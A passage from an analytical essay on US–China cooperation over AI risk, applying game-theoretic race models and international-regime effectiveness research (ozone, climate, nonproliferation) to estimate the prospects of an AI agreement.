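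The two countries oppose each other on many other subjects. In May 2026 they set up a Board of Trade to bargain over goods such as food and energy. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* points out that they left out advanced chips, AI, military technology, Taiwan and export controls. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres.

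A dispute over one issue can destroy cooperation on another. Russia stopped inspections under the New START nuclear treaty in 2022 and suspended its participation the next year. Wasil and colleagues note that Vladimir Putin gave Western support for Ukraine as the main reason, which was unrelated to how well the treaty was working. A crisis over Taiwan could destroy an AI agreement in the same way.

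Still, the cleavages are not completely cumulative. The United States controls chips that China wants, and China controls rare earths that American manufacturers need. In November 2025 China suspended its newest restrictions on rare earths, while the United States cut tariffs and suspended one of its export rules. The two governments can therefore trade concessions even on sensitive goods, though these deals have so far been temporary.

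### When a catastrophe would hurt the winner too

All of this assumes that winning the AI race benefits the winner. But if a country wins and then loses control of its AI, it suffers along with everyone else. Joint restraint could then be in each country's own interest.

Suppose two countries each choose whether to restrain their AI development or race. If both restrain, each gets a payoff of 3. If only one races, it pulls ahead and gets 5, while the other gets 0. If both race, neither pulls ahead and each gets 1. If either country races, there is also a probability p of a catastrophe that lowers each country's payoff by 20, which reduces both expected payoffs by 20p. The table gives Country 1's expected payoffs for three values of p.

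| Country 1 | Country 2 | No risk | p = 5% | p = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrains | Restrains | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Races | Restrains | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Restrains | Races | 0 | −1 | −4 |
| Races | Races | 1 | 0 | −3 |

At a risk of 5 per cent, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Country 1 does better by racing whether Country 2 restrains (4 instead of 3) or races (0 instead of −1). At 20 per cent, racing against a country that restrains brings only 1, so Country 1 prefers joint restraint. But if it expects Country 2 to race, it still does better by racing (−3 instead of −4). Game theorists call this second game a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone.

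With these payoffs, the right choice depends on trust once the risk of catastrophe, p, exceeds 10 per cent. Country 1 should then restrain itself if it thinks the probability that Country 2 will do the same is at least 1/(20p − 1). That threshold is 50 per cent when the risk is 15 per cent, and 33 per cent when the risk is 20 per cent.

An agreement needs less enforcement in a stag hunt than in a prisoner's dilemma, because nobody gains by cheating a partner who complies. Inspectors only have to reassure each side that the other is complying, and heavy fines are unnecessary. Even reassurance is difficult for AI, because outsiders can barely observe a training run.

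Both governments also have to believe that the risk is high, because the lower estimate decides the outcome. If Country 1 puts the risk at 20 per cent and Country 2 at 5 per cent, Country 2 will race whatever Country 1 does, and Country 1 will race because it expects this. Experts' estimates fall on both sides of 10 per cent, and perhaps the two presidents' views do too. Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, whereas Xi took a more measured tone and said AI must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026).

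The threshold of 10 per cent depends on the invented payoffs. If a catastrophe would cost 200 instead of 20, the threshold falls to 1 per cent. If a leader could gain 9 instead of 5 by racing alone, its threshold rises to 30 per cent. If each country subtracts half of the other's payoff from its own, as in Snidal's account of relative gains, the threshold in the original game rises to 35 per cent. People who agree about the probability of catastrophe can therefore disagree about which game the two countries are playing.

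The table also assumes that a second racing country adds no risk. If a second racer added more than 5 percentage points of risk, Country 1 would do better to hold back even when Country 2 raced. The added risk could be that large if competitors cut corners to stay ahead of each other.

### How a race affects safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how far competitors would cut corners on safety. In the model, several teams compete to build the first truly powerful AI. Each has a random capability between 0 and a number µ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.4, its AI has a 40 per cent chance of succeeding and a 60 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

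A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster. Enmity, e, is 0 for a team that does not mind who wins and 1 for a team that considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are five teams, µ is 2, e is 1 and nobody knows any team's capability, even their own. The teams settle on a safety level of 0.4. If one team lowered its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning would rise by 0.005. Each win is worth 0.4, so it would gain 0.002. But it already wins a fifth of the time, and those wins would become more dangerous, which would cost it a fifth of 0.01, or 0.002. The gain and the loss cancel out, so no team has a reason to change. The general formula for the safety level is µ/(en), capped at 1, where n is the number of teams.

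In this example, each team can expect a payoff of 0.08, because it wins a fifth of the time and succeeds in 40 per cent of those cases. If all five chose full safety, each could expect 0.2. But a team that then lowered its safety by 0.01 would gain 0.005 and lose only 0.002. The race is a prisoner's dilemma with five players and many levels of safety.

The probability of disaster depends on how many teams there are and what they know. The figures below again use µ = 2 and e = 1.

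| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Two teams that know neither their own strength nor their rival's choose full safety, because each expects to win half the time and so bears much of the risk it creates. Information makes them less safe, because a team that knows it is weak has to take risks to have a chance of winning, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cannot be careful without risking its lead.

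When every team's capability is public, the leader's safety equals its lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. If the lead is 0.4 and e is 0.5, the leader chooses 0.8. To overtake it, the second team would have to lower its own safety below 0.4. Its AI would then succeed less than 40 per cent of the time, so overtaking would be worth less than 0.4. If it lets the leader win, it gets half the value of an AI that succeeds 80 per cent of the time, which is worth 0.4. The second team therefore has no reason to overtake, but it would if the leader chose a safety level above 0.8.

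More teams can also make a race safer. If teams know only their own capability, and capability matters much more than cutting corners, only the weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. When µ is 5 and e is 0.5, the probability of disaster falls from 3 per cent with two teams to 1.3 per cent with five.

Lower enmity always reduces the probability of disaster. If enmity (e) falls from 1 to 0.5 in the table's five-team race, that probability drops from 60 to 20 per cent when the teams have no information, and from 67 to 45 per cent when all information is public.

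Supporters of American chip controls argue that a longer lead would give American developers time to be careful, and in the model it would. But the controls may also increase enmity (e). If they widened a lead from 0.4 to 0.6 and raised e from 0.5 to 1, the leader's safety would fall from 0.8 to 0.6 under the formula.

The result about information concerns how capable the rivals are, whereas inspectors check whether the rivals are keeping an agreement. The result is therefore not an argument against inspections, though in practice an inspector might learn about both. Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy can get in the way of trust.

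In 2022, Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe built a model that combines features of nuclear arms races and patent races. Hatz reports that closely matched competitors are especially dangerous in this model too. It also implies that investment in safety can increase the total risk by encouraging developers to deploy immature systems sooner. For example, if a system has a 40 per cent chance of causing a disaster if deployed, and a 10 per cent chance of being deployed, the total risk is 4 per cent. If safety research halves the danger to 20 per cent but raises the chance of deployment to 50 per cent, the total risk rises to 10 per cent.

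A leader may not be able to count on a long lead. Hatz also covers Toby Ord's history of the Manhattan Project, which Soviet spies penetrated despite its security. Ord concludes that the main ideas behind powerful AI would leak too, so rivals would stay close behind and the leader would have little time for safety work at the end. Distillation and open-weight models probably strengthen his point.

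### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes restraining rival states through threats rather than trust. Under its version of nuclear deterrence, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", no state can expect to reach superintelligence alone because rivals can attack its AI infrastructure. The other two parts of the strategy are making the United States more competitive and keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors.

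Sabotage would lower the reward for racing alone, which is 4 in the payoff table when the risk of catastrophe is 5 per cent. If sabotage worked half the time and left the racing country with 0, the expected reward would drop to 2, which is less than the 3 from joint restraint. The prisoner's dilemma would become a stag hunt even though neither government thought a catastrophe was likely.

For the threat of sabotage to work, a state must know how close its rival is to a dangerous system, which is hard to judge from outside, and it must be able to damage the right data centres without starting a war. Hatz notes that Seth Baum and colleagues proposed nearly the opposite in 2022. They suggested that rival AI powers could coexist fairly peacefully if each threatened to retaliate against attacks on its essential AI infrastructure. The two ideas undermine each other, because a credible threat of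 retaliation makes a threat of sabotage less credible.

### Who wants limits and who resists them

The two leading states, the United States and China, are both laggards on limits to capability. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta's scheme would predict this for the United States, which has the most to give up and a president who sees little danger. China also has a lot to give up, but its government talks more about the risks, so the scheme would put it closer to an intermediate. The European Union already has binding rules for developers and would lose less from a cap, because Mistral is its only developer near the frontier. Most other countries have no frontier developer, so the scheme would class them as pushers if they feel vulnerable and bystanders if they do not.

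Some members of the US Congress are also pushers. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would prohibit superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal department for the technology. Congress has not passed it. Casar has since named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026).

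The Republicans lost ground in the November midterm elections (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). That may help such bills, but Trump could veto them, and Congress would need a two-thirds majority in both houses to override him. Opponents can also argue that an American ban would leave China without American competition. In the payoff table, a country that holds back alone does worse than one that joins the race, unless a second racing country adds a lot of risk.

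Meanwhile, the two governments have kept talking. During Trump's visit to Beijing in May, they agreed to establish shared guardrails for advanced models (MLex's *US, China agree on AI safeguards for advanced models* (2026)). In Washington in September, they created a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The White House called the dialogue a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, after Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese State Council called it an "AI Dialogue" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026)).

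According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the September summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought its working groups could help stop disputes from escalating. In its account of the talks, China said the two sides could jointly prevent the misuse of AI (Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026)). In November, Bessent said he also expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). A week later, no public statement had explained who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

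At their meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Bessent, who announced this, said AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". The US government thus agreed with its rival to something close to an assurance that the Pentagon had refused to give Anthropic, one of its suppliers. But the pledge is vague, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how it will work. Both governments also give up little by making it, because most political leaders would want to keep control of their own weapons anyway.

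The two presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. So far they have agreed on warnings, testing and human command, where their interests largely coincide, and nothing they have announced would require either country to build a less capable model. The incident channel could still help if the problem is a stag hunt. If each government learns of the other's accidents, both may come to see the risk as higher and the other side as more honest.

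### Comparisons with ozone and climate

Other writers have compared AI with the ozone and climate regimes. *Governing the Unprecedented*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, surveys some of their work and finds that several comparisons start well but then go off topic, in one case to AI's carbon footprint.

On the Effective Altruism Forum, Tom Dlal calls ozone depletion an exceptionally easy problem and a poor guide to harder ones such as AI, because the CFC industry was concentrated, had few factories and had easy substitutes for its products. A commenter replies that AI is concentrated too, with a handful of frontier developers in a single country. Both are partly right. Dlal overstates how easy the substitutes were, since most were not ready when governments signed the Montreal Protocol. The commenter is right about concentration but leaves out the Chinese companies that are only months behind.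 CFC producers could also sell the replacements, while AI developers have no comparable product.

*The success and failure of the Montreal Protocol* stresses the urgency that the ozone hole created. A serious AI accident might do the same and raise Washington's and Beijing's estimates of the risk. But nobody could blame the ozone hole on a hostile power. If Chinese AI agents crippled American hospitals, Washington might conclude that it needed a longer lead over China, and the accident would increase enmity as well as fear.

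Tech Policy Press' *After Paris* compares the AI rivalry with the American backlash against the Kyoto Protocol, which exempted China from emission cuts. In 2023 the House of Representatives unanimously passed the "PRC Is Not a Developing Country Act". The Kyoto comparison is the most useful of the climate comparisons, because American politicians would probably object even more strongly to an AI treaty that exempted China. The Kyoto exemption threatened American industry, and an AI exemption would threaten American military power as well.

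The climate newsletter *Notes from the other existential risk* warns against assuming that China will always obstruct agreement. Climate campaigners long saw China as an obstacle, but it now makes over 80 per cent of the world's solar panels and installs more renewable capacity than all other countries combined. The warning is fair, but China changed partly because clean energy became a huge export industry. To change in the same way on AI, it would need a way to profit from restraint.

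The World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) proposes requiring developers to hold tradable permits for large amounts of computing power. Developers that neglected safety would pay more, and random audits with rising penalties would make compliance cheaper than evasion. The plan could give companies in one country a reason to invest in safety. But a carbon market only has to limit total emissions, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from. With AI, a single unsafe training run could cause a catastrophe however little computing power was used in total. The permits also would not help the United States and China agree on a cap.

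Most of these comparisons treat AI as one problem. The ozone and climate regimes are reasonable models for loss of control and misuse, because in both, governments tried to prevent a harm that few of them wanted. They are poor models for rivalry, where one side wants the other to lose. Arms control fits rivalry better. The START treaties limited the nuclear weapons of two hostile states and let each inspect the other. The Biological Weapons Convention, by contrast, has no formal inspections, and Wasil and colleagues describe how the Soviet Union secretly violated it until defectors exposed the programme. The United States rejected one proposal for verifying that convention because it might have exposed companies' secrets, and AI developers would surely raise the same objection.

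### Malignity scores

The scores below are judgements based on this evidence and were not systematically coded, as those of Miles's team were. They are on the team's scale, from 1 (predominantly benign) to 4 (strongly malign), and reflect how the American and Chinese governments appear to see each AI problem in late 2026.

| Problem | Incongruity | Asymmetry | Cumulative cleavages | Malignity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
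| Ozone | Present at first | Present | Absent | 3, later 1 or 2 |
| Climate | Present | Present | Present | 4 |
| AI: loss of control | Present | Absent | Present | 3 |
| AI: misuse | Present | Present | Absent | 3 |
| AI: rivalry | Present | Present | Present | 4 |

Loss of control has no strong asymmetry, because either country could cause a catastrophe and both would suffer. It still scores 3, since neither government appears worried enough to give up capability for safety. If both came to believe they were in a stag hunt, the score would fall only to 2, because each would still need proof that the other was holding back.

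Misuse is an asymmetric problem because Chinese companies rely heavily on publishing their models' weights, while the leading American developers sell supervised access. A company that publishes weights gains customers and influence, while many of the victims of misuse live in other countries. But criminals attack both countries, and Western companies have released open-weight models too, including Mistral's Large 4 and Amazon's Ergo, so the sides do not simply follow the wider US–China rivalry. Biological weapons alone would score 2, since hardly any government could hope to gain from a pandemic. Cyberattacks are harder to agree on because governments use the same tools to spy on each other.

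Rivalry scores 4 because the parties want incompatible things. The exception is accidental war, which both want to avoid. A score of 2 would be reasonable for that narrower problem.

Rivalry also affects the other two scores. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) classifies race dynamics as an amplifier that makes every other risk from AI more likely and more severe, because competitors deploy systems before testing them adequately. Rivalry also makes agreement harder, since a government that fears falling behind will treat even a sensible safety limit as a concession to its rival.

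## How well problem structure has predicted success

AI's malignity scores tell us little about the chances of success unless states have solved malign problems less often than benign ones. Two research teams have tested this by turning expert judgements about dozens of regimes into numbers. Malign problems seem harder to solve, but uncertainty about the facts matters at least as much, and regimes do worst when a problem is both malign and poorly understood.

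### Two datasets

Miles, Underdal and their colleagues built the Oslo-Seattle dataset, which has 37 usable cases from 14 regimes. The International Regimes Database covers 23 regimes, including those for climate and ozone, and divides them into 92 elements. Two experts, usually a political scientist and a lawyer, separately completed the same questionnaire for 80 of these elements, and one expert completed it for each of the other 12. This produced 172 completed questionnaires, but two experts' answers about the same element are not independent observations, so the effective sample is smaller than 172.

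| | Oslo-Seattle | International Regimes Database |
|---|---|---|
| Regimes | 14 | 23 |
| Cases | 37 | 172 codings of 92 elements |
| Variables | 33 | More than 200 |
| Basis of the codes | The team's own case studies | Experts' answers to a questionnaire |
| Measures of success | Change in behaviour, and progress from the no-regime counterfactual towards the collective optimum | Compliance and improvement in the problem, each multiplied by a rating of how far the regime caused it |

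The Oslo-Seattle standard is harder to meet, because a regime can achieve a lot and still fall far short of the collective optimum. Young reports that regimes changed behaviour in half of the Oslo-Seattle cases and did much to solve the problem in 35 per cent. In the other database, regimes had a significant or very strong influence in 52 per cent of the situations where the problem improved. That figure leaves out every situation where the problem stayed the same or got worse, so it is not a success rate.

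Codes are judgements, so it matters whether different coders agree. Breitmeier and colleagues compared the scores for regimes that appear in both datasets, which had different coders, and found no systematic difference in malignity. The coders disagreed more about power, and where they did, those for the International Regimes Database put pushers in the stronger position about 70 per cent of the time.

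### Malignity and uncertainty

Breitmeier and colleagues first measured how closely each variable was related to success. They used partial correlations, which remove the part of the link that a third variable can account for, and averaged the results over different third variables. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and a negative one means that success tends to fall as the variable rises.

| Measure of success | Malignity | Uncertainty |
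|---|---|---|
| Oslo-Seattle: change in behaviour | −0.11 | −0.36 |
| Oslo-Seattle: problem solving | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| International Regimes Database: compliance | −0.27 | −0.30 |
| International Regimes Database: improvement in the problem | −0.31 | −0.20 |

In the Oslo-Seattle data, malignity shares about 1 per cent of its variation with change in behaviour, and uncertainty shares about 13 per cent (both figures are squared correlations). The average correlation for malignity is printed as −0.11, but the range beside it runs only from −0.02 to −0.09, so at least one of these numbers is a misprint, though all of them are close to zero. Underdal's team had expected malignity to matter more by itself.

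With only about 30 cases, a true correlation anywhere between roughly −0.45 and 0.25 could easily produce a result of −0.11, so these figures do not show that malignity is harmless. Because that range includes the −0.27 from the other database, the two datasets may be consistent.

Breitmeier and colleagues also used logistic regression, which simultaneously estimates how several variables change the odds of success. In one Oslo-Seattle model, each step up the uncertainty scale cuts the odds of a change in behaviour by about 80 per cent. Each step up the malignity scale cuts them by about 24 per cent, but the margin of error runs from a 72 per cent cut to a doubling.

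In the International Regimes Database, malignity has almost no link to compliance once the regression controls for uncertainty. Neither malignity nor uncertainty separately has a statistically significant effect on whether the problem improves, but a score that combines them does. Each step up that score lowers the odds of improvement by roughly 60 to 80 per cent.

Underdal had already found this interaction in the Oslo-Seattle data. Good knowledge reduced the damage from malignity, while high malignity and high uncertainty together were worse than the sum of their separate effects. One likely reason is that when the evidence is uncertain, a government that would lose from a rule can say it is waiting for better evidence, and the others cannot easily tell whether it is sincere. If the evidence is clear, it has to defend its interests openly. Uncertainty matters less when the problem is benign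 because hardly any government wants an excuse to delay.

A third method, qualitative comparative analysis, identifies combinations of conditions that are enough to produce an outcome. In the Oslo-Seattle data, all but one of the combinations that led to success included good knowledge, and six of the nine that led to failure included poor knowledge. In the other database, every successful combination included good knowledge. Some of these patterns rest on only a handful of cases, and they don't mean that knowledge guarantees success. The climate regime is a counterexample.

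### Odds of 19 to 1 and 1 to 8

Underdal summarised the Oslo-Seattle results as odds. Odds of 19 to 1 mean 19 successes for every failure, a probability of success of 19/20. Odds of 1 to 8 mean one success for every eight failures, a probability of 1/9.

| Problem | Knowledge of it | Capacity to solve it | Odds of success | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not malign | Fairly good | High | 19 to 1 | 95% |
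| Malign | Highly uncertain | Low | 1 to 8 | 11% |

The two rows differ in malignity, knowledge and capacity, so the gap between 95 and 11 per cent is not due to malignity alone. Capacity covers the regime's institutions, the distribution of power and the quality of leadership. Success means a significant or major improvement in behaviour, which may still leave the problem unsolved.

The odds of 19 to 1 are presumably an estimate from a statistical model rather than a count of actual regimes, so they are less exact than they look. In their later analysis, Breitmeier and colleagues had only 12 Oslo-Seattle cases that counted as non-malign, and 19 successes and one failure would require 20.

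### When powerful pushers help

In the Oslo-Seattle data, the distribution of power was more strongly linked to behaviour than any other feature of the problem or the regime's capacity. Regimes changed behaviour more when power favoured the pushers, with an average partial correlation of 0.40. The same calculation for compliance in the International Regimes Database gave −0.17, which seems to contradict the Oslo-Seattle result.

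Breitmeier and colleagues largely resolved the conflict by separating malign problems from benign ones. The correlation between pushers' power and compliance was 0.53 where the parties' interests clashed most and −0.14 where their interests largely coincided. This makes sense, because governments that already want the same thing don't need to be pushed.

The finding is plausible and fits the Oslo-Seattle results, but it has two limits. Powerful pushers made little difference to whether the problem itself improved, even where interests clashed. The pattern also reverses if researchers measure malignity as the incentive to break the rules instead of as incompatible interests.

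The effect of voting rules seems to depend on power too. In a later study of the Oslo-Seattle data, Underdal found that replacing consensus with a qualified majority helped mainly, and perhaps only, where power favoured the pushers. A majority rule lets a strong coalition act without the last few laggards, but it cannot create that coalition. The ozone regime had both, since its parties can vote by a two-thirds majority to speed up a phase-out and the United States was a pusher. Young adds that a regime seems to need the support of a coalition of influential states, both at the start and at critical moments later, though it does not need a single dominant one.

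### Predicting improvement and decline

The regression models for change in behaviour classified between 77 and 89 per cent of the Oslo-Seattle cases correctly. This overstates their predictive power, because the models were fitted to those same cases. For improvement in the problem, the core model classified only 63 per cent of the cases in the International Regimes Database correctly, compared with about 50 per cent for random guessing.

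In a harder test, Breitmeier and colleagues examined whether changes in a regime's circumstances predict changes in its effectiveness. They compared regimes before and after major turning points, with 19 comparisons for each Oslo-Seattle measure and about 50 for each measure in the other database. The model identified 72 per cent of the Oslo-Seattle cases in which behaviour improved and 55 per cent of those in which problem solving improved. In the other database it identified about 80 per cent of the improvements, but at least half of the improvements it predicted did not happen.

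The model missed every decline that occurred, and none of the declines it predicted took place in either dataset. The actual declines were all in the International Regimes Database's measure of improvement in the problem, so the evidence comes from few cases. But the failure is serious for anyone who wants to know whether an agreement will last. Young's examples of regimes that worked for a time and then declined or collapsed include the North Pacific fur seal regime, which was an early success because of its payments to Canada and Japan.

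About two-thirds of the wrong predictions for the International Regimes Database were too optimistic, while 75 to 80 per cent of those for the Oslo-Seattle data were too pessimistic. The Oslo-Seattle result fits the conclusion of Miles and colleagues that regimes did better than their model predicted.

### Number of actors, abatement cost and industry concentration

Breitmeier and colleagues report no model that includes the number of key actors, abatement cost or industry concentration as a separate variable. The Oslo-Seattle malignity score combines the type of problem with asymmetry and cumulative cleavages. The score in the other database combines the incentive to break the rules with the incompatibility of interests. A high abatement cost would probably raise either score, but the results don't show how much of malignity's effect is due to cost.

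Support for these three variables therefore comes from theory and case studies. Mitchell and colleagues say that problems involving only a few states, such as managing a river basin or protecting polar bears, are easier to solve than global ones. They also point out that regimes can cut emissions more easily when cheap and profitable alternatives exist, as they did for CFCs but not for fossil fuels.

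Comparing ozone with climate cannot show which variable matters most. Climate involves more key states, higher costs, a less concentrated industry and a more malign conflict of interests. Any of these differences, or all of them together, could explain much of the gap in results. To separate their effects, researchers would need cases such as a malign problem with few actors and cheap substitutes, or a benign one with many actors and expensive substitutes.

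### Whether design matters more than malignity

Young argues that a regime's design often matters more to its success than whether the problem is benign or malign. He says a badly designed regime can fail at a fairly easy problem, and gives the example of Atlantic tuna, which generally friendly states have failed to conserve. A well-designed regime can also succeed at a problem that most people consider malign, he argues, as in Antarctica, for which leading states launched a successful regime at the height of the Cold War.

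These examples are weaker evidence than they look, because friendly states can face a malign problem and hostile states a benign one. Mitchell describes overfishing as almost the perfect example of a collaboration problem, and good relations between governments don't remove the temptation to overfish. In Antarctica, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up little. They mainly had to keep out weapons that neither had placed there and set aside disputes over territory that had little economic value at the time. Problem structure could therefore explain both results about as well as design does.

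The International Regimes Database supports Young's argument better. The depth and density of a regime's rules (roughly, how much they demand and how much they cover) had partial correlations of 0.40 with compliance and 0.33 with improvement in the problem, both slightly stronger than those for malignity. Depth and density also remained significant in every regression model that included them. Breitmeier and colleagues suspect that avoiding very shallow rules matters more than having the deepest ones.

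By contrast, legally binding rules had almost no link to compliance, and regimes with them did less to improve the problem than regimes without them, possibly because states accept a legal obligation more readily when it requires little of them. Regimes that relied on enforcement did about as well as those that relied on helping members comply.

Kalfagianni and Young (2022), in *The politics of multilateral environmental agreements lessons from 20 years of INEA*, draw similar lessons from 147 articles in one journal. Their conditions for success include attention to implementation, credible leadership and the ability to adapt, all of which people can change. But they also advise negotiators to match each part of an agreement to the features of the problem. If they are right, how well a design works depends on the problem, so researchers cannot simply ask whether structure or design matters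 more.

### Why structure and design are hard to separate

Mitchell points out that problem structure also shapes regime design, a difficulty social scientists call endogeneity. States tend to write strict rules for problems they can already solve, so strict rules may accompany success without causing it.

Suppose states face 50 easy problems and 50 hard ones. They solve 80 per cent of the easy problems and 20 per cent of the hard ones, whatever rules they write. But they choose strict rules for 40 of the easy problems and only 10 of the hard ones.

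| | Solved with strict rules | Solved with weak rules |
|---|---|---|
| Easy problems | 32 of 40 | 8 of 10 |
| Hard problems | 2 of 10 | 8 of 40 |
| All problems | 34 of 50 (68%) | 16 of 50 (32%) |

The bottom row seems to show that strict rules double the success rate, although in this example they have no effect. A researcher can discover this by comparing strict and weak rules separately for easy problems and for hard ones. But if states had chosen strict rules for every easy problem and weak rules for every hard one, this comparison would be impossible. Mitchell calls this extreme "perfect endogeneity" and doubts that it is common, because it would mean that negotiators never had a real choice.

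His example is the trade in endangered species, which can involve far more people than the production of ozone-depleting chemicals. Their number made the wildlife rules harder to enforce and influenced which enforcement rules states wrote and how much they let campaign groups help with monitoring. If the ozone rules worked better, the reason could be the direct effect of the number of actors, its effect on the rules' design, or both.

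Changes in behavior over time are also hard to explain. Fishing agreements often become stricter as scientists learn more about the stock. If fleets then catch less, they may be obeying the stricter rules, or they may have learned that heavy fishing will ruin them.

The Oslo-Seattle team chose cases that varied in both problem structure and power, whereas Mitchell, using tuna treaties as his example, recommends choosing cases that are similar in both. The team's approach was right for testing whether structure matters, but it makes the effect of regime design hard to isolate.

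Mitchell and colleagues add that the best evidence of a regime's influence usually comes from laggards, because a pusher would probably have changed its behaviour anyway. If an important laggard changes and nothing else explains it, the regime probably caused the change.

### A review of 224 studies

In a 2022 review, Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues examined 224 studies of treaties in all fields and pooled the results of the 82 more rigorous ones. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman's summary for policymakers, reports that treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects and that only those on trade and finance have consistently worked. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, the sea and security had no reliable benefit on average.

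The review reports much less success than the two regime datasets, though a regime can succeed greatly, as the Montreal Protocol did, even when the average effect is small. Mitchell and colleagues describe the same gap within environmental research, where case studies usually find at least moderate effects and statistical studies often find little. For instance, most statistical studies of Europe's air pollution protocols found little effect on emissions. The gap may exist partly because statistical studies measure the average effect on all members, while case studies look for evidence that a regime changed some of them. Both regime datasets rely on case studies or expert opinion, so their success rates may be too high.

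The success of trade treaties fits the theory of problem structure. If a country breaks a trade agreement, its partners can raise tariffs on that country alone, whereas they cannot exclude a country that keeps polluting from the benefits of a stable climate. But Hoffman's team grouped treaties by subject and did not score them for malignity, so other differences between trade and the environment could explain the result.

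The review also tested whether treaty design affected effectiveness. According to York University's *Do international treaties actually work* (2022), enforcement was the only feature negotiators could change that seemed likely to improve treaties outside trade and finance. Enforcement here means penalties such as financial sanctions or expulsion from the treaty's bodies. Clauses on complaints, oversight and transparency had no link to effectiveness.

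This conflicts with the International Regimes Database, in which enforcement had no clear advantage. It also conflicts with the research that Mitchell and colleagues cite in favour of transparency, which can make a regime more legitimate and help others shame rule-breakers. Endogeneity may explain some of the disagreement. States that already intend to comply have little to fear from sanctions, so they may be more willing to include sanctions in a treaty. Transparency clauses are easier to accept, even for governments that plan to ignore the treaty.

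### The nuclear nonproliferation case

Of the 14 Oslo-Seattle regimes, nuclear nonproliferation is the closest to AI because it concerns a dangerous technology that rival states want. Miles wrote the chapter on it, which covers 1945 to 1995.

Breitmeier and colleagues pool the cases and publish no separate malignity score for nonproliferation. The order of the cases in the book gives some indication that the verdict on the regime was mixed. The book begins with effective regimes such as ozone, continues with those of mixed performance, and places nonproliferation directly after two of these, satellite telecommunication and Pacific salmon.

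A mixed verdict on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty would be reasonable. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. American alliances and the cost of building a bomb would have discouraged some countries even without a treaty. The study also ended before India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998 and before North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003. The statistical models failed to predict setbacks of this kind.

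The case fits the finding about pushers. The United States and the Soviet Union were enemies, but both wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons, and both had the power to press their allies. This is encouraging for efforts to prevent AI misuse, since the United States and China might both want to keep dangerous capabilities away from third parties. It is less encouraging for efforts to limit the rivalry between them, because the nonproliferation treaty did not require the two superpowers to give up their own weapons by any fixed date.

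### Placing AI in the Oslo-Seattle model

The Oslo-Seattle model uses a value for each of malignity, uncertainty and capacity. Loss of control and rivalry are malign and poorly understood. Misuse is also malign, but the evidence on it is better.

Institutional capacity is low for all three. The Oslo-Seattle index of capacity covers a regime's decision rule, its options for acting quickly, and the roles of its secretariat and meeting chairs. AI has a UN dialogue that cannot make binding rules and a new incident channel between the United States and China. The distribution of power is also unfavourable, because the two strongest states are laggards on capability limits.

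Loss of control and rivalry therefore match the conditions for odds of 1 to 8, and misuse falls between the two published figures. But these odds do not mean that an AI treaty would have an 11 per cent chance of working.

The first reason is the small number of cases. By a rough calculation, if researchers learned enough about loss of control to lower its uncertainty by one step, the regression coefficient for uncertainty would raise the probability of success from 11 per cent to about 39 per cent. But the margin of error in that coefficient alone allows anything from 9 to 80 per cent.

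The codes are also judgements. Oslo-Seattle coders rated problems with decades of history, while anyone scoring AI has to judge a problem that changes within months and has no main treaty to study. A one-point difference on the malignity scale could easily come from the coder's judgement rather than the problem itself.

Most of the cases are environmental, such as whaling and sulphur emissions, so the findings may not apply to a military technology. Breitmeier and colleagues warn that models of collective action have a fairly strong record on the environment and trade but seem much less useful for human rights. Young makes a similar point within environmental politics, arguing that some of the most notable features of the ozone regime would not work for climate.

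The datasets also contain only problems for which states created a regime. Dimitrov, Sprinz, DiGiusto and Kelle call the missing cases "nonregimes" and criticize researchers for largely ignoring them. For example, governments have no regulatory agreement on tactical nuclear weapons or deforestation.

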